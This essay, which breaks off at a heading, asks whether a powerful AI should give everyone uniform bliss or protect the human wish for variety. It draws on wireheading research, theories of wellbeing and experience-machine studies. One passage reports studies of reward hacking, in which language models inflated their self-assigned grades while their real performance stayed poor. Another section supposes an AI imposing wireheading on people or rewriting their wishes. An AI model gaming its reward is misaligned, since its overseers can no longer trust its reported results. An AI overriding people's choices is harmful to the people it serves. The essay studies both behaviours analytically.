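# Should a friendly AI protect the human wish for varied experience, or give people uniform bliss?

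## What are wireheading and friendly AI, and what is in dispute?

Wireheading is the production of pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally bring it. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence discuss it mostly as a thought experiment, because it separates feeling good from doing what normally makes people feel good. In January 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and AI, asked why a powerful AI that could keep everyone safe and rewire any brain should not put everyone into permanent bliss. Many of the 246 comments on the post, "Welcome to Heaven", came from readers who simply did not want that. The contributor had asked for a better reason, since such an AI could also change what people want.

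The answer depends partly on what is good for people, which philosophers have long disputed, and partly on what an AI may do to people for their own good. Someone can be sure about one of these questions and undecided about the other.

### Two meanings of wireheading

Larry Niven coined the word "wireheading" in his 1969 science fiction novella *Death by Ecstasy*. He had in mind experiments from the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats repeatedly pressed a lever to receive the current.

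AI researchers have since borrowed the word for machines. Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that is supposed to rise when the system does its task well. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of that reward instead of doing the task. They trained two small language models and, in one version of the experiment, used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. When one model summarised news articles, its grades rose to about 0.95 while the true score of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, the reward and the true score were both about 0.20.

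*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes simulated agents in a situation closer to that of the rats. The agents were rewarded for relieving artificial "needs", and some could also take an action that reset all the needs at once. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents learned to solve the puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents that relied on resetting missed out on reward, because an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then solved the puzzle would have received more.

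An engineer can fault the machines in both experiments because they stopped doing their jobs. The question about permanent bliss concerns only humans, who have no designer and no job in that sense, so a critic of human wireheading has to show that it makes a person's life go worse. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, also distinguishes an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum from an AI that makes humans feel good by acting on their brains.

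Even when applied to humans, "wireheading" has a narrow and a wide definition. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Wireheading* starts with artificial stimulation of the brain, then extends the term to any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling that fails to realise what people value. Heroin, cigarettes and gambling count under the wide definition. But calling pleasure "counterfeit" assumes that pleasure without its usual causes lacks something, which hedonists deny. The narrow definition suits the dispute better because it describes a method without assuming that the result is good or bad.

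The dispute also assumes that the device works. The essay *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* acknowledges that stimulation might make a person crave more of it without enjoying it, but replies that people could presumably learn what they are stimulating and aim for pleasure itself. Someone who rejects wireheading only because the present technology is crude has no objection to the version an advanced AI could offer.

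### Friendly AI and terminal values

A friendly AI is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than humans, whose goals are good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recalls that Bill Hibbard, in a book published in 2002, proposed programming a future superintelligence to maximise human happiness. Researchers now speak more often of the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that the values behind an AI's actions match human values.

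*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) presents a modern relative of the older idea. The group, from several universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They decline to choose a single ideal of the good life, and would let individuals and communities decide which goals a system pursues. The 2010 question leaves no room to avoid choosing, because an AI that can give everyone permanent bliss either does so or does not.

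If a friendly AI existed, the practical objections to wireheading would no longer apply. A wirehead today would neglect food and work, and other people would have to support them. A friendly AI would supply safety and practically unlimited wealth, so nobody would go hungry or burden anyone else. The remaining question is whether the wirehead's life is a good one. Calling the AI "friendly" doesn't settle this, because a hedonist and a critic of hedonism can both hope for a friendly AI and expect opposite things of it.

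The dispute depends largely on whether variety is a terminal value, which is something a person values for its own sake and not only as a means. Money is the usual example of a means. Suppose a woman travels every summer to a country she has never seen. If she values new places only for the enjoyment, a device that supplied the same enjoyment would give her everything she wants from travel. But if seeing new places is a terminal value for her, the device would leave out something she wants, however good she felt. We can't tell from her trips which is true, because each one gives her both novelty and enjoyment.

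### What the theories of wellbeing imply for a contented wirehead

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is good for a person in itself, as opposed to what is useful or morally admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into hedonism, desire theories (here called preference theory) and objective-list theories. A contented wirehead is a convenient test case for all three. This is a healthy person who is kept in intense pleasure by a device, does nothing and wants nothing else.

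**Hedonism** is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only suffering is bad. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of reading a novel or solving a problem, as well as of food and sex. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, so the wirehead, whose pleasure is intense and never stops, may well have the best life anyone has ever had.

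Critics answer with cases like the oyster, in which a soul waiting to be born chooses between eighty years of fulfilling human life and life as a barely sentient oyster, with a faint pleasure that lasts as long as the soul likes. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life at any length, but by Bentham's measure it would be the better one if it lasted long enough. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by counting the quality of a pleasure as well as its intensity and duration, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill could therefore think poorly of the wirehead, depending on which pleasure the device supplies. The standard objection to Mill is that if being noble makes a pleasure more valuable, pleasantness is no longer the only thing that counts, so the theory is no longer hedonism.

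**Preference theory** is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want comes about. It has to actually come about, so a man who wants to write a great novel and merely believes that he is writing one has not got what he wants. The theory is hard to apply to a wirehead because his preferences before and after the operation may differ. He now wants the current to continue, and it does, but he may earlier have wanted children, travel, and never to become a wirehead. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* gives the example of a person whom others wirehead by force, who may afterwards have an even stronger preference that the stimulation should not stop.

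Adding up the satisfied wants in a life is a poor measure of how well it goes. Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire each morning for another dose. The addict satisfies many desires, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the addict better off. Preference theorists can respond by giving priority to a person's wishes about their life as a whole, which protects someone who would rather not become an addict or a wirehead.

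Others count what a person would want with full information. They have in mind someone like a monk who entered a monastery as a young child and chooses to stay because he has no idea of life outside. This amendment can support wireheading, because a person who has never felt anything like maximal pleasure is in much the same position as the monk.

**Objective-list theory** is the view that several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) mentions knowledge, friendship and achievement. Pleasure is usually on the list too. On this view, a wirehead has a poor life because he has plenty of pleasure but almost none of the other goods.

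Variety is not usually on the list, however, so an objective-list theorist who wants to defend it must either add it or show that the other goods depend on it, as learning depends on there being something new to learn. Critics also call the theory elitist because it allows that a thing can be good for people who get nothing out of it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, on which a friendship, for example, benefits only people who want or enjoy it. This change hardly helps the case for wireheading, because the wirehead still has no friends to enjoy.

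### Four futures

The contented wirehead is an extreme case, and defenders of lifelong happiness complain that critics rarely consider any other. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* calls the rat at its lever a stereotype of lifelong bliss. *Wireheading Done Right* proposes combining wireheading with a systematic exploration of different states of consciousness, so that pleasure comes directly from the brain but experience still changes. Whether people feel good all the time and whether they feel the same thing all the time are independent questions, so combining their answers gives four possible futures.

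| Future | What it is like | Pleasure | Variety | Contact with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | Every mind has the same maximally pleasant experience, without change | Maximal | None | No dealings with the world, but no illusions about it |
| Varied bliss | People are always happy but still do, learn and feel different things | Very high | High | Yes |
| Simulated life | People are as happy and as busy as in varied bliss, inside a simulation | Very high | High | No, except perhaps with other users |
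| Ordinary life | People lead varied lives in which pleasure mixes with boredom, failure and pain | Lower | High | Yes |

Uniform bliss, unlike varied bliss, rules out all activities that need one moment to differ from the last. The wiki entry on GreaterWrong describes a civilisation of wireheads, fed and maintained by robots, who are as happy as possible but have no art, love or scientific discovery. This is an objection to uniform bliss, but varied bliss can include all of those things, so a person who raises it may not object to permanent happiness.

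Varied bliss differs from the simulated life in its contact with reality. A woman in varied bliss who believes that she has written a novel has written one. Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. If it provides an objection to any of these options, it is to the simulated life. The objection largely does not apply to uniform bliss either, since a mind in that state need not have any beliefs about novels that could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a milder machine, on which users make genuine choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world. Their friendships would be real even if the mountains were not, but many opponents of hedonism would still refuse to plug in.

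Varied bliss is more pleasant than ordinary life. Anyone who still prefers ordinary life has to believe that low moods and disappointments are worth having for themselves, or that nobody can achieve or love anything without them. This is much stronger than the claim that variety matters, and people often conflate the two. One reader replied to the 2010 post that he wanted to go on thinking and doing things even if it made him less happy. That is a reason to prefer ordinary life to uniform bliss, but not to varied bliss, where he could think and do things without giving up happiness.

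A strict hedonist ranks the same four futures differently, by pleasure alone. Varied bliss and the simulated life are equally good if they are equally pleasant, and ordinary life comes last. Uniform bliss comes first if variety reduces pleasure at all, because it is defined as the most pleasant experience possible. So the test of how much someone values variety is how much pleasure they would give up for it when everyone is already very happy.

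### Imposing, permitting and preventing

People who agree on which future is best could still disagree about what an AI should do. The AI might impose wireheading on people whether or not they agree, or first alter their wishes so that they do agree. The AI might permit it, leaving the means available to anyone who chooses it. Or the AI might prevent it by withholding the means or stopping those who try.

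No theory of wellbeing is enough by itself to decide between these. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold a highly elitist view of the good life and a strict liberal view that forbids paternalistic interference. Such a person would think the wirehead's life wretched but would still permit it. Hedonists can also leave the choice to others. Another reader of the 2010 post wanted to be a wirehead but had no particular desire to impose it on others.

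Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A man who asks an AI to keep the device away from him on bad days has consented to guidance, and an AI that refuses him the device on those days is carrying out his wish. An AI that denies everyone the device, including people who have thought about it for years and want it, overrides people's choices, just as an AI that installs it in everyone does. Those who want to protect the human wish for variety therefore have to say whether they would protect it only from the AI or also from people who have that wish and would rather give it up.

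## What do experiments show people want besides pleasure?

Anyone who asks an AI to protect the human wish for variety assumes that people have this wish and want more from new things than pleasure. Neuroscientists have tested part of this assumption by stimulating the brains of rats and people. Philosophers and psychologists have asked people which life they would choose, and left them alone in a room with nothing to do.

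### Rats and patients who stimulated their own brains

Olds and Milner made their discovery because of a surgical mistake. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was new to brain surgery and placed his first rat's electrode well forward of the intended site. He let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did this when the rat was in a particular corner, it kept going back there, and when he chose another spot, it came to prefer that one instead. Psychologists at the time treated "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms and took reward to mean pleasure, so it seemed natural to conclude that the electrode produced pleasure.

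For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a lever, a procedure described in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. For three hours, each press sent a current into the rat's brain, and for another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed the lever again and again while it worked. Rats with electrodes at some other sites did all they could to avoid the current, and at many sites it made no difference.

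Later experiments showed how hard rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rats pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour when it sent current to certain parts of the brain. When the pedal did nothing, a rat still stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach another pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to get the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get a meal.

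But how long the rats kept pressing the lever depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed for as long as they physically could, and this became the popular image of wireheading. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

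The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. His best-known subject, called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression who agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. The experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19, given a button, stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period. He did so 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions, and he protested whenever the staff took the device away.

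Researchers disagree about what B-19 felt. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth as well as sexual arousal, and Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, added euphoria and relaxation. The psychologist Kent Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach reviewed the published reports and pointed out in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011) that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the stimulation felt nice. The current alone never brought him to orgasm, and it didn't replace sex for him. It made him want more sex, just as it made him want to press the button again. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of reading what he wanted into his data. After fifty years it is hard to know what B-19 felt, and because he had come to the experiment from police custody,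 he was not in a good position to contradict his doctor.

Another patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks. According to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the button he pressed most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The same button greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed it. Heath had already concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients would stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

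*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, though again no orgasm. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged to have her access limited, but each time she soon demanded the device back. When doctors turned on the electrode in the clinic, she felt extreme thirst and an undercurrent of anxiety along with the erotic feelings. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

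### Wanting and liking

Berridge's explanation is that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a thing and liking it. Liking is the pleasure of having something, while wanting is the drive to get it. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells.

Neuroscientists, including Berridge, once believed that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which he co-wrote, describes a problem with this belief. Addictive drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should be able to take less of a drug and enjoy it just as much, but nobody thought addiction worked that way.

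To test the old view, Berridge needed to measure pleasure in animals that can't describe it, so he watched their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The response varies with pleasure as well as taste. Hungry rats lick their lips more than full ones do when given the same sugar, just as people enjoy food more when they are hungry.

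Earlier researchers had removed the dopamine from rats' brains and found the rats stopped looking for sugary food, which seemed to show they no longer enjoyed it. Berridge removed the dopamine too, but then fed the rats the sugar himself. BBC's *The science of addiction* reports that, to his surprise, they liked it as much as ever, even though they had lost the drive to get it.

Raising dopamine changed behaviour in the opposite direction, again without changing pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a LessWrong post about this research, describes mice with raised dopamine that worked harder for sweet food and were harder to distract from it, but showed no more sign of enjoying it than ordinary mice. In another experiment, Berridge attached an electrified metal stick to a rat's cage. An ordinary rat learns to stay away after one or two small shocks. A rat whose dopamine system he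 had activated sniffed and nuzzled the stick, got shocked, and came back to it repeatedly for several minutes.

These results depend on facial expressions being a good measure of pleasure, but people can describe their feelings, and the results for people are similar. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine, does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge is a poor predictor of how much they say they like the drug, but a much better predictor of how much more of it they say they want.

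Another experiment shows that an animal can want something it has never enjoyed. Rats dislike water that is saltier than the sea. Researchers paired a signal, such as a sound, with this salty taste until the rats disliked the signal too. Then they made the rats sodium-deficient, which laboratory rats almost never are because their food contains plenty of salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that the signal now attracted the rats, although every dose of salt they could remember had tasted bad.

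*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes the same reversal in the activity of dopamine cells. When a normal rat tasted the salty solution, the cells' activity fell below its usual level, and the rat licked less. After sodium depletion, the rat licked eagerly, and the cells' activity rose to higher peaks than researchers had seen with sugar. Although salt tastes good to a rat that lacks it, the rat wants the salt before it has enjoyed it, so the memory of past pleasure can't explain the wanting.

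These findings count against the idea that people want only pleasure. But hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, not what drives them, so the findings don't refute it. A hedonist can say that the rat drawn to the electrified stick wants something bad for it, which is why we should count liking rather than wanting.

The same finding is awkward for defenders of variety, because curiosity might sometimes work like the rat's attraction to the stick. A man who spends his evening opening one news story after another may not enjoy them, and he may not defend the habit the next morning. Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish this kind of pull, which need not be conscious, from conscious desires for particular goals. The woman with the thalamic electrode seems to have had both, since she craved the current but also wanted someone to take the dial away. An AI trying to give her what she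 wanted would have to decide which of the two to act on.

Compulsive lever-pressing therefore does not prove great pleasure. B-19 and the woman may have been pressing for something they wanted intensely but hardly enjoyed. Advocates of wireheading can't use them as evidence of bliss, and critics can't use the woman's misery to show what a life of maximal pleasure would be like.

Some other patients have described what sounds like real pleasure. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013) reported the first case in which an electrode produced the ecstasy of orgasm on its own, in a patient with epilepsy, in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* (2020) describes two people who felt euphoria when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One of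 them laughed and said he "could do this all day". He was also seeing places from his childhood and landscapes he had never visited, and he longed to be in them, so it's hard to tell how much of his pleasure came directly from the stimulation and how much came from the scenes.

Pleasure from an electrode can also wear off while the current stays on. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a man with Parkinson's disease who laughed whenever his electrode was active. He found this funny at first, but as the stimulation went on, the laughter became annoying and then unpleasant, and he asked the doctors to stop.

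A reliable pleasure device might have to act on different parts of the brain. Researchers have found several "hedonic hotspots" in rats, each about a cubic millimetre, where a tiny injection of an opioid makes a sweet taste more pleasant. The hotspots depend on one another, so suppressing opioid signals in one can cancel the effect of stimulating another. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) has since reported another in a region that receives signals from the nose. These injections enhance the pleasure a rat already gets from a sweet taste. Producing constant pleasure without that taste would be a further step, but nothing in this work suggests that an advanced AI could not do it.

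### The experience machine

Brain stimulation reveals much more about what drives people than about what they would choose after thinking it over. Nozick's experience machine, the tank that supplies any experiences its user likes, is about that kind of choice. In the version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), users pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then leave the tank for a few hours to choose the next two years. Inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.

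The argument against hedonism runs as follows:

1. If only experiences mattered to how well a person's life goes, a life in the machine would be better for almost anyone than the life they have now.
2. A person who understood this, and had only their own good to consider, would then have no reason to refuse.
3. But most people would refuse, and they seem to have good reason to.
4. So something other than experience matters to how well a life goes.

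Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He suggested that they also want to be a certain sort of person, and it is hard to say whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. The third thing he suggested they want is contact with a reality that other people didn't make up.

The third premise is the weakest. If people refuse because they dislike the idea of the tank or are attached to the life they have, their refusal isn't evidence about whether reality has value. Several philosophers have tried to find out why people refuse by changing the story.

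De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the usual question of whether people would enter an experience machine. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been in one all along, by mistake, and could now stay or leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with only 13% of those told they would wake up as prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Most surprisingly, only half of those told they would wake up as multimillionaire artists in Monaco wanted to leave.

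If most people cared greatly about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard explains the result by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever life one is used to. On his account, this bias leads people to refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's version and to refuse to leave it in De Brigard's. The sample was small, though, and leaving would have meant losing everyone the students thought they knew. Half of them would still have left, which suggests that reality matters a good deal to some people.

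In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) first gave students a version close to Nozick's original thought experiment, and 84% refused to plug in. Many of their reasons, such as fear that the machine would malfunction, conflicted with the terms of the offer. He then wrote a version in which neither option was more familiar. A stranger learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without noticing the switches, and he must now choose one permanently. People split almost evenly on which choice would be best for the stranger himself.

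So a large part of the usual refusal seems to come from familiarity and mistrust. But asking about a stranger may also bias the answers, because people might recommend a comfortable illusion to someone they have never met and still not want it for themselves or their children.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, suspected that the machinery itself put people off. Only 29% of their participants would plug into a machine that gave them nothing but pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose to 53% when a pill did the same job, and to 89% when a pill instead improved how well people functioned in their actual lives. Most people would therefore accept artificial help that left them living their own lives, which fits varied bliss better than it fits the simulated life.

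Together, the tests make Nozick's third premise much less secure than it looked in 1974. Many people care about reality, but the number depends heavily on how the scenario is described. Even if everyone refused the machine, that would show only what people want, and a hedonist could still reply that they were wrong about what is good for them.

These experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether people want variety, because Nozick's machine can supply it endlessly. Its users could climb a mountain on Monday, conduct an orchestra on Tuesday, and choose something entirely different two years later. Someone who refuses must be objecting to the loss of reality, or to something else about the tank. Someone who loves variety might even plug in to get more of it, since few real lives offer as much.

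The offer in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is closer to uniform bliss. Scientists connect a person to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch both into deep space so that nobody can interfere. The post says that most people decline, but it cites no survey. Accepting would also separate a person from their family and everything else on Earth, so people could decline for that reason without caring about variety.

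One reader of the post objected that a machine without varied pleasures could not deliver the maximal pleasure it promised, because he or she saw variety as part of what makes a life pleasant. Another reader doubted that people's statements about such machines are worth much, and predicted that the streets would be empty if a good one were easy to get. He may be right, but Berridge's experiments distinguish wanting from liking, so empty streets would show that people wanted the machine but would not show whether they liked it.

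### Do people want variety?

A more direct approach is to take variety away. Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just Think*, left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. Many did not enjoy it. In one of the studies, participants first tried a mild electric shock, and 42 said they would pay to avoid another. Each of the 42 then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Twelve of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once, including one man who pressed it 190 times.

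People will evidently accept some pain to break up a dull quarter of an hour. But curiosity could explain a single press, and B-19's case shows that it's risky to infer a motive from button presses. *Self-Inflicted Pain out of Boredom* (Nederkoorn and colleagues, 2016) addressed part of this problem by comparing films. People who watched a monotonous film gave themselves more shocks than people who watched a neutral one, while a sad film had no such effect. This suggests that monotony, rather than bad feeling in general, led them to shock themselves.

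Even so, the results don't transfer easily to uniform bliss. The people in the bare room were bored, which is unpleasant. A mind in uniform bliss would not be bored, because by definition it has the most pleasant experience possible. A hedonist can accept all of Wilson and colleagues' findings and argue that people need variety for now because their brains make monotony unpleasant.

A better test is whether people will give up pleasure for variety. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman tested this on a small scale with music in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (1999). People choosing what to hear next often switched to a song they liked less, and they enjoyed it less than they would have enjoyed hearing their favourite again. A hedonist can explain this too, since people remembered the more varied sequences more fondly and may have been choosing a better memory. They also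 gave up only a little enjoyment of one song.

The best evidence about what people want from their lives as a whole comes from the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi. He calls a life "psychologically rich" if it is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Such a life can include a good deal of unhappiness. The philosopher Lorraine Besser, who has worked with him, argues that interest is a value distinct from pleasure. In *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023), she holds that an interesting experience can be worth having in the same way as a pleasant one. That claim depends on whether variety is good in itself, while Oishi's surveys measure only whether people want it.

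Oishi and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, asked people in nine countries whether they would ideally have a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life. Depending on the country, about 50% to 70% chose the happy life. Most of the rest chose the meaningful life, and about 7% to 17% of all respondents chose the psychologically rich one.

In the same paper, researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most, and then how their lives would have been different if they could undo it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Much smaller shares picked the rich life as their ideal. But a woman may regret turning down a job abroad for some other reason, even if she believes it would have made her life richer.

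On their face, the nine-country figures count against the claim that humans in general want variety more than happiness. When people have to choose one of the three lives, most choose the happy one. If an AI had to give everyone the same one and went by majority vote, it would choose the happy life nearly everywhere.

The survey asked people to rank three lives, but someone who ranks a happy life above an eventful one may still want some events. The happy life was also a human life, presumably with friends, meals and changes of season, and nobody was asked to exchange these for a single unchanging feeling. Choosing the happy life is therefore compatible with wanting varied bliss, and it gives little support to uniform bliss. To find out how many people want variety at all, a researcher would have to offer them two very happy lives, one varied and the other slightly happier but always the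 same.

The minority's answers show that some people would put variety ahead of happiness when they can't have the most of both. If the lowest national share held worldwide, that would be more than half a billion people. An AI would override what they said they wanted most if it imposed uniform bliss on everyone, and it would do the same to far more people if it imposed an eventful life.

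## Is the wish for variety a value in itself?

Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that humans value variety for its own sake. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most to the future, and thought the future would lose most of its value if any one of them disappeared.

Yudkowsky argues that animals never find anything better if they only repeat what has worked before, so our ancestors evolved a feeling that pushed them to try other things. In his account, humans then came to want new things for their own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. So by "boredom" he means a lasting preference for a steady supply of new insight, not just the bad feeling of a dull afternoon.

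*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* supports the first step of this argument. In three experiments, people felt more bored when their surroundings offered little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more. The second step, from a useful feeling to a terminal value, is harder to test.

The wish for variety is a product of evolution, but so are sympathy and the capacity for pleasure. A hedonist who argues that the wish deserves no special protection because of its origin would have to explain why the same argument does not count against pleasure.

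### Which repetitions are boring

People don't mind some kinds of repetition, such as breathing in the same way for decades or living under the same laws of physics every day. But Yudkowsky thinks that playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever ought to be boring, even if the colours changed slightly in each game. To a first approximation, he counts an activity as new if a person learns something from it, and the player would learn nothing from the new colours.

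He makes two exceptions. One is for very basic, unavoidable repetition that supports other activities, such as breathing or cell division, even though it teaches nothing. The other is for very general activities, such as thinking, that are part of who a person is and can take countless forms. To illustrate the second, he imagines a physicist who tires of changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan instead. He thinks people should seek novelty at the level between these two, where one game, book or problem differs from the next.

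A conscious chess program might enjoy every game because each one looks different. If it then gained access to its own code and saw that it had been running the same few steps all along, it might find the games all alike, even though they hadn't changed. An AI that wanted to protect variety would therefore need to know the level at which people care about it. If it merely counted differences, it could satisfy its measure with superficial changes, such as new colours.

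One reader of the essay proposed a simpler rule that people don't get bored with something while it is a means to something else. The rule fits breathing, thinking and pressing the jump button in a video game. It doesn't fit packing boxes for a living, which a man may find tedious even though it pays his rent.

### Would any rational agent seek novelty?

Another reader argued that boredom is useful to any agent with goals, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways of reaching its goals. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI would want variety without anyone building that in. Yudkowsky answers that searching for the best option differs from wanting new options to keep coming.

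An example shows the difference. An agent picks one option in each round and wants the highest total reward. A known option always gives 8. An untried option has a 10% chance of always giving 10 and a 90% chance of always giving 0, and one try reveals which.

If *N* rounds remain and the agent never tries the new option, it gets 8*N*. If it tries the new option once, it can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 in that round. In each of the other *N* − 1 rounds, it will get 10 with probability 0.1, and will otherwise go back to the option that pays 8, so it can expect 8.2 per round. Its expected total is

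1 + 8.2(*N* − 1) = 8.2*N* − 7.2.

This is more than 8*N* only if more than 36 rounds remain. With 1,000 rounds left, the agent should try the new option, because it can expect 8,192.8 instead of 8,000. With 10 rounds left, it should not, because it can expect only 74.8 instead of 80.

Now suppose there are twenty untried options with the same odds, and 1,000 rounds left. The agent tries one after another until it finds one that pays 10. If none of them pays 10, which has about a 12% chance of happening, it returns to the option that pays 8. Either way, it explores for at most 20 rounds, then repeats the best option it knows for the remaining 980 or more.

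*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online companion to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the same pattern on a much larger scale. A superintelligent AI wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe. Once it expects no real improvement, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

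The reader who thought boredom useful to every agent replied that an agent like this stops exploring only because it has run out of things worth exploring. That is true, and for a million years the cheesecake eater might look more adventurous than any human. But it would stop once further searching was no longer useful, while someone who values novelty for itself would still have a reason to continue.

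An agent without this value also has no reason to acquire it. It can estimate how useful information is likely to be and investigate when the estimate is high enough, without enjoying any of it. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* compares a pill that would make such an agent curious to a drug that makes a person feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the drug would not make anyone better at shopping for groceries. If the agent did care about feeling good, it could make itself feel good all the time, whether or not it discovered anything.

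The example also suggests how to tell the two kinds of agent apart. In the last round, an agent that explores only for the reward will never try the new option, because it can expect only 1 instead of 8. Someone who understands the odds and still tries it must value trying something new for its own sake at more than 7.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues put people in a similar position. Sixty-three participants moved through a network of images by clicking on discs, and had to reach a goal image five times. In one part of the network, clicking only moved them at random among fifty images. The participants knew there were three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The researchers arranged the network so that nearly every route to a goal led to the same one, and varied how much that goal was worth.

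Participants whose goal was worth 4 francs had nothing better to find, but some of them still spent time in the random part. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs had a reason to look further, but they searched for just as long in the last rounds as in the earlier ones, even though by then they could in principle have worked out that the random part led nowhere. At the end, most participants could draw most of the path to the goal, so they had not simply got lost. Simulated agents that sought novelty behaved similarly.

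So people explore more than they would if they wanted novelty only as a means to money. They may still have wanted it as a means to pleasure, if they liked seeing new images. Or they may have felt drawn to the images without liking them, as Berridge's rats were drawn to the electrified stick. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that the same tendency may help explain why people overuse social media, and few people would want an AI to protect that use of their time.

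### Interest as progress in learning

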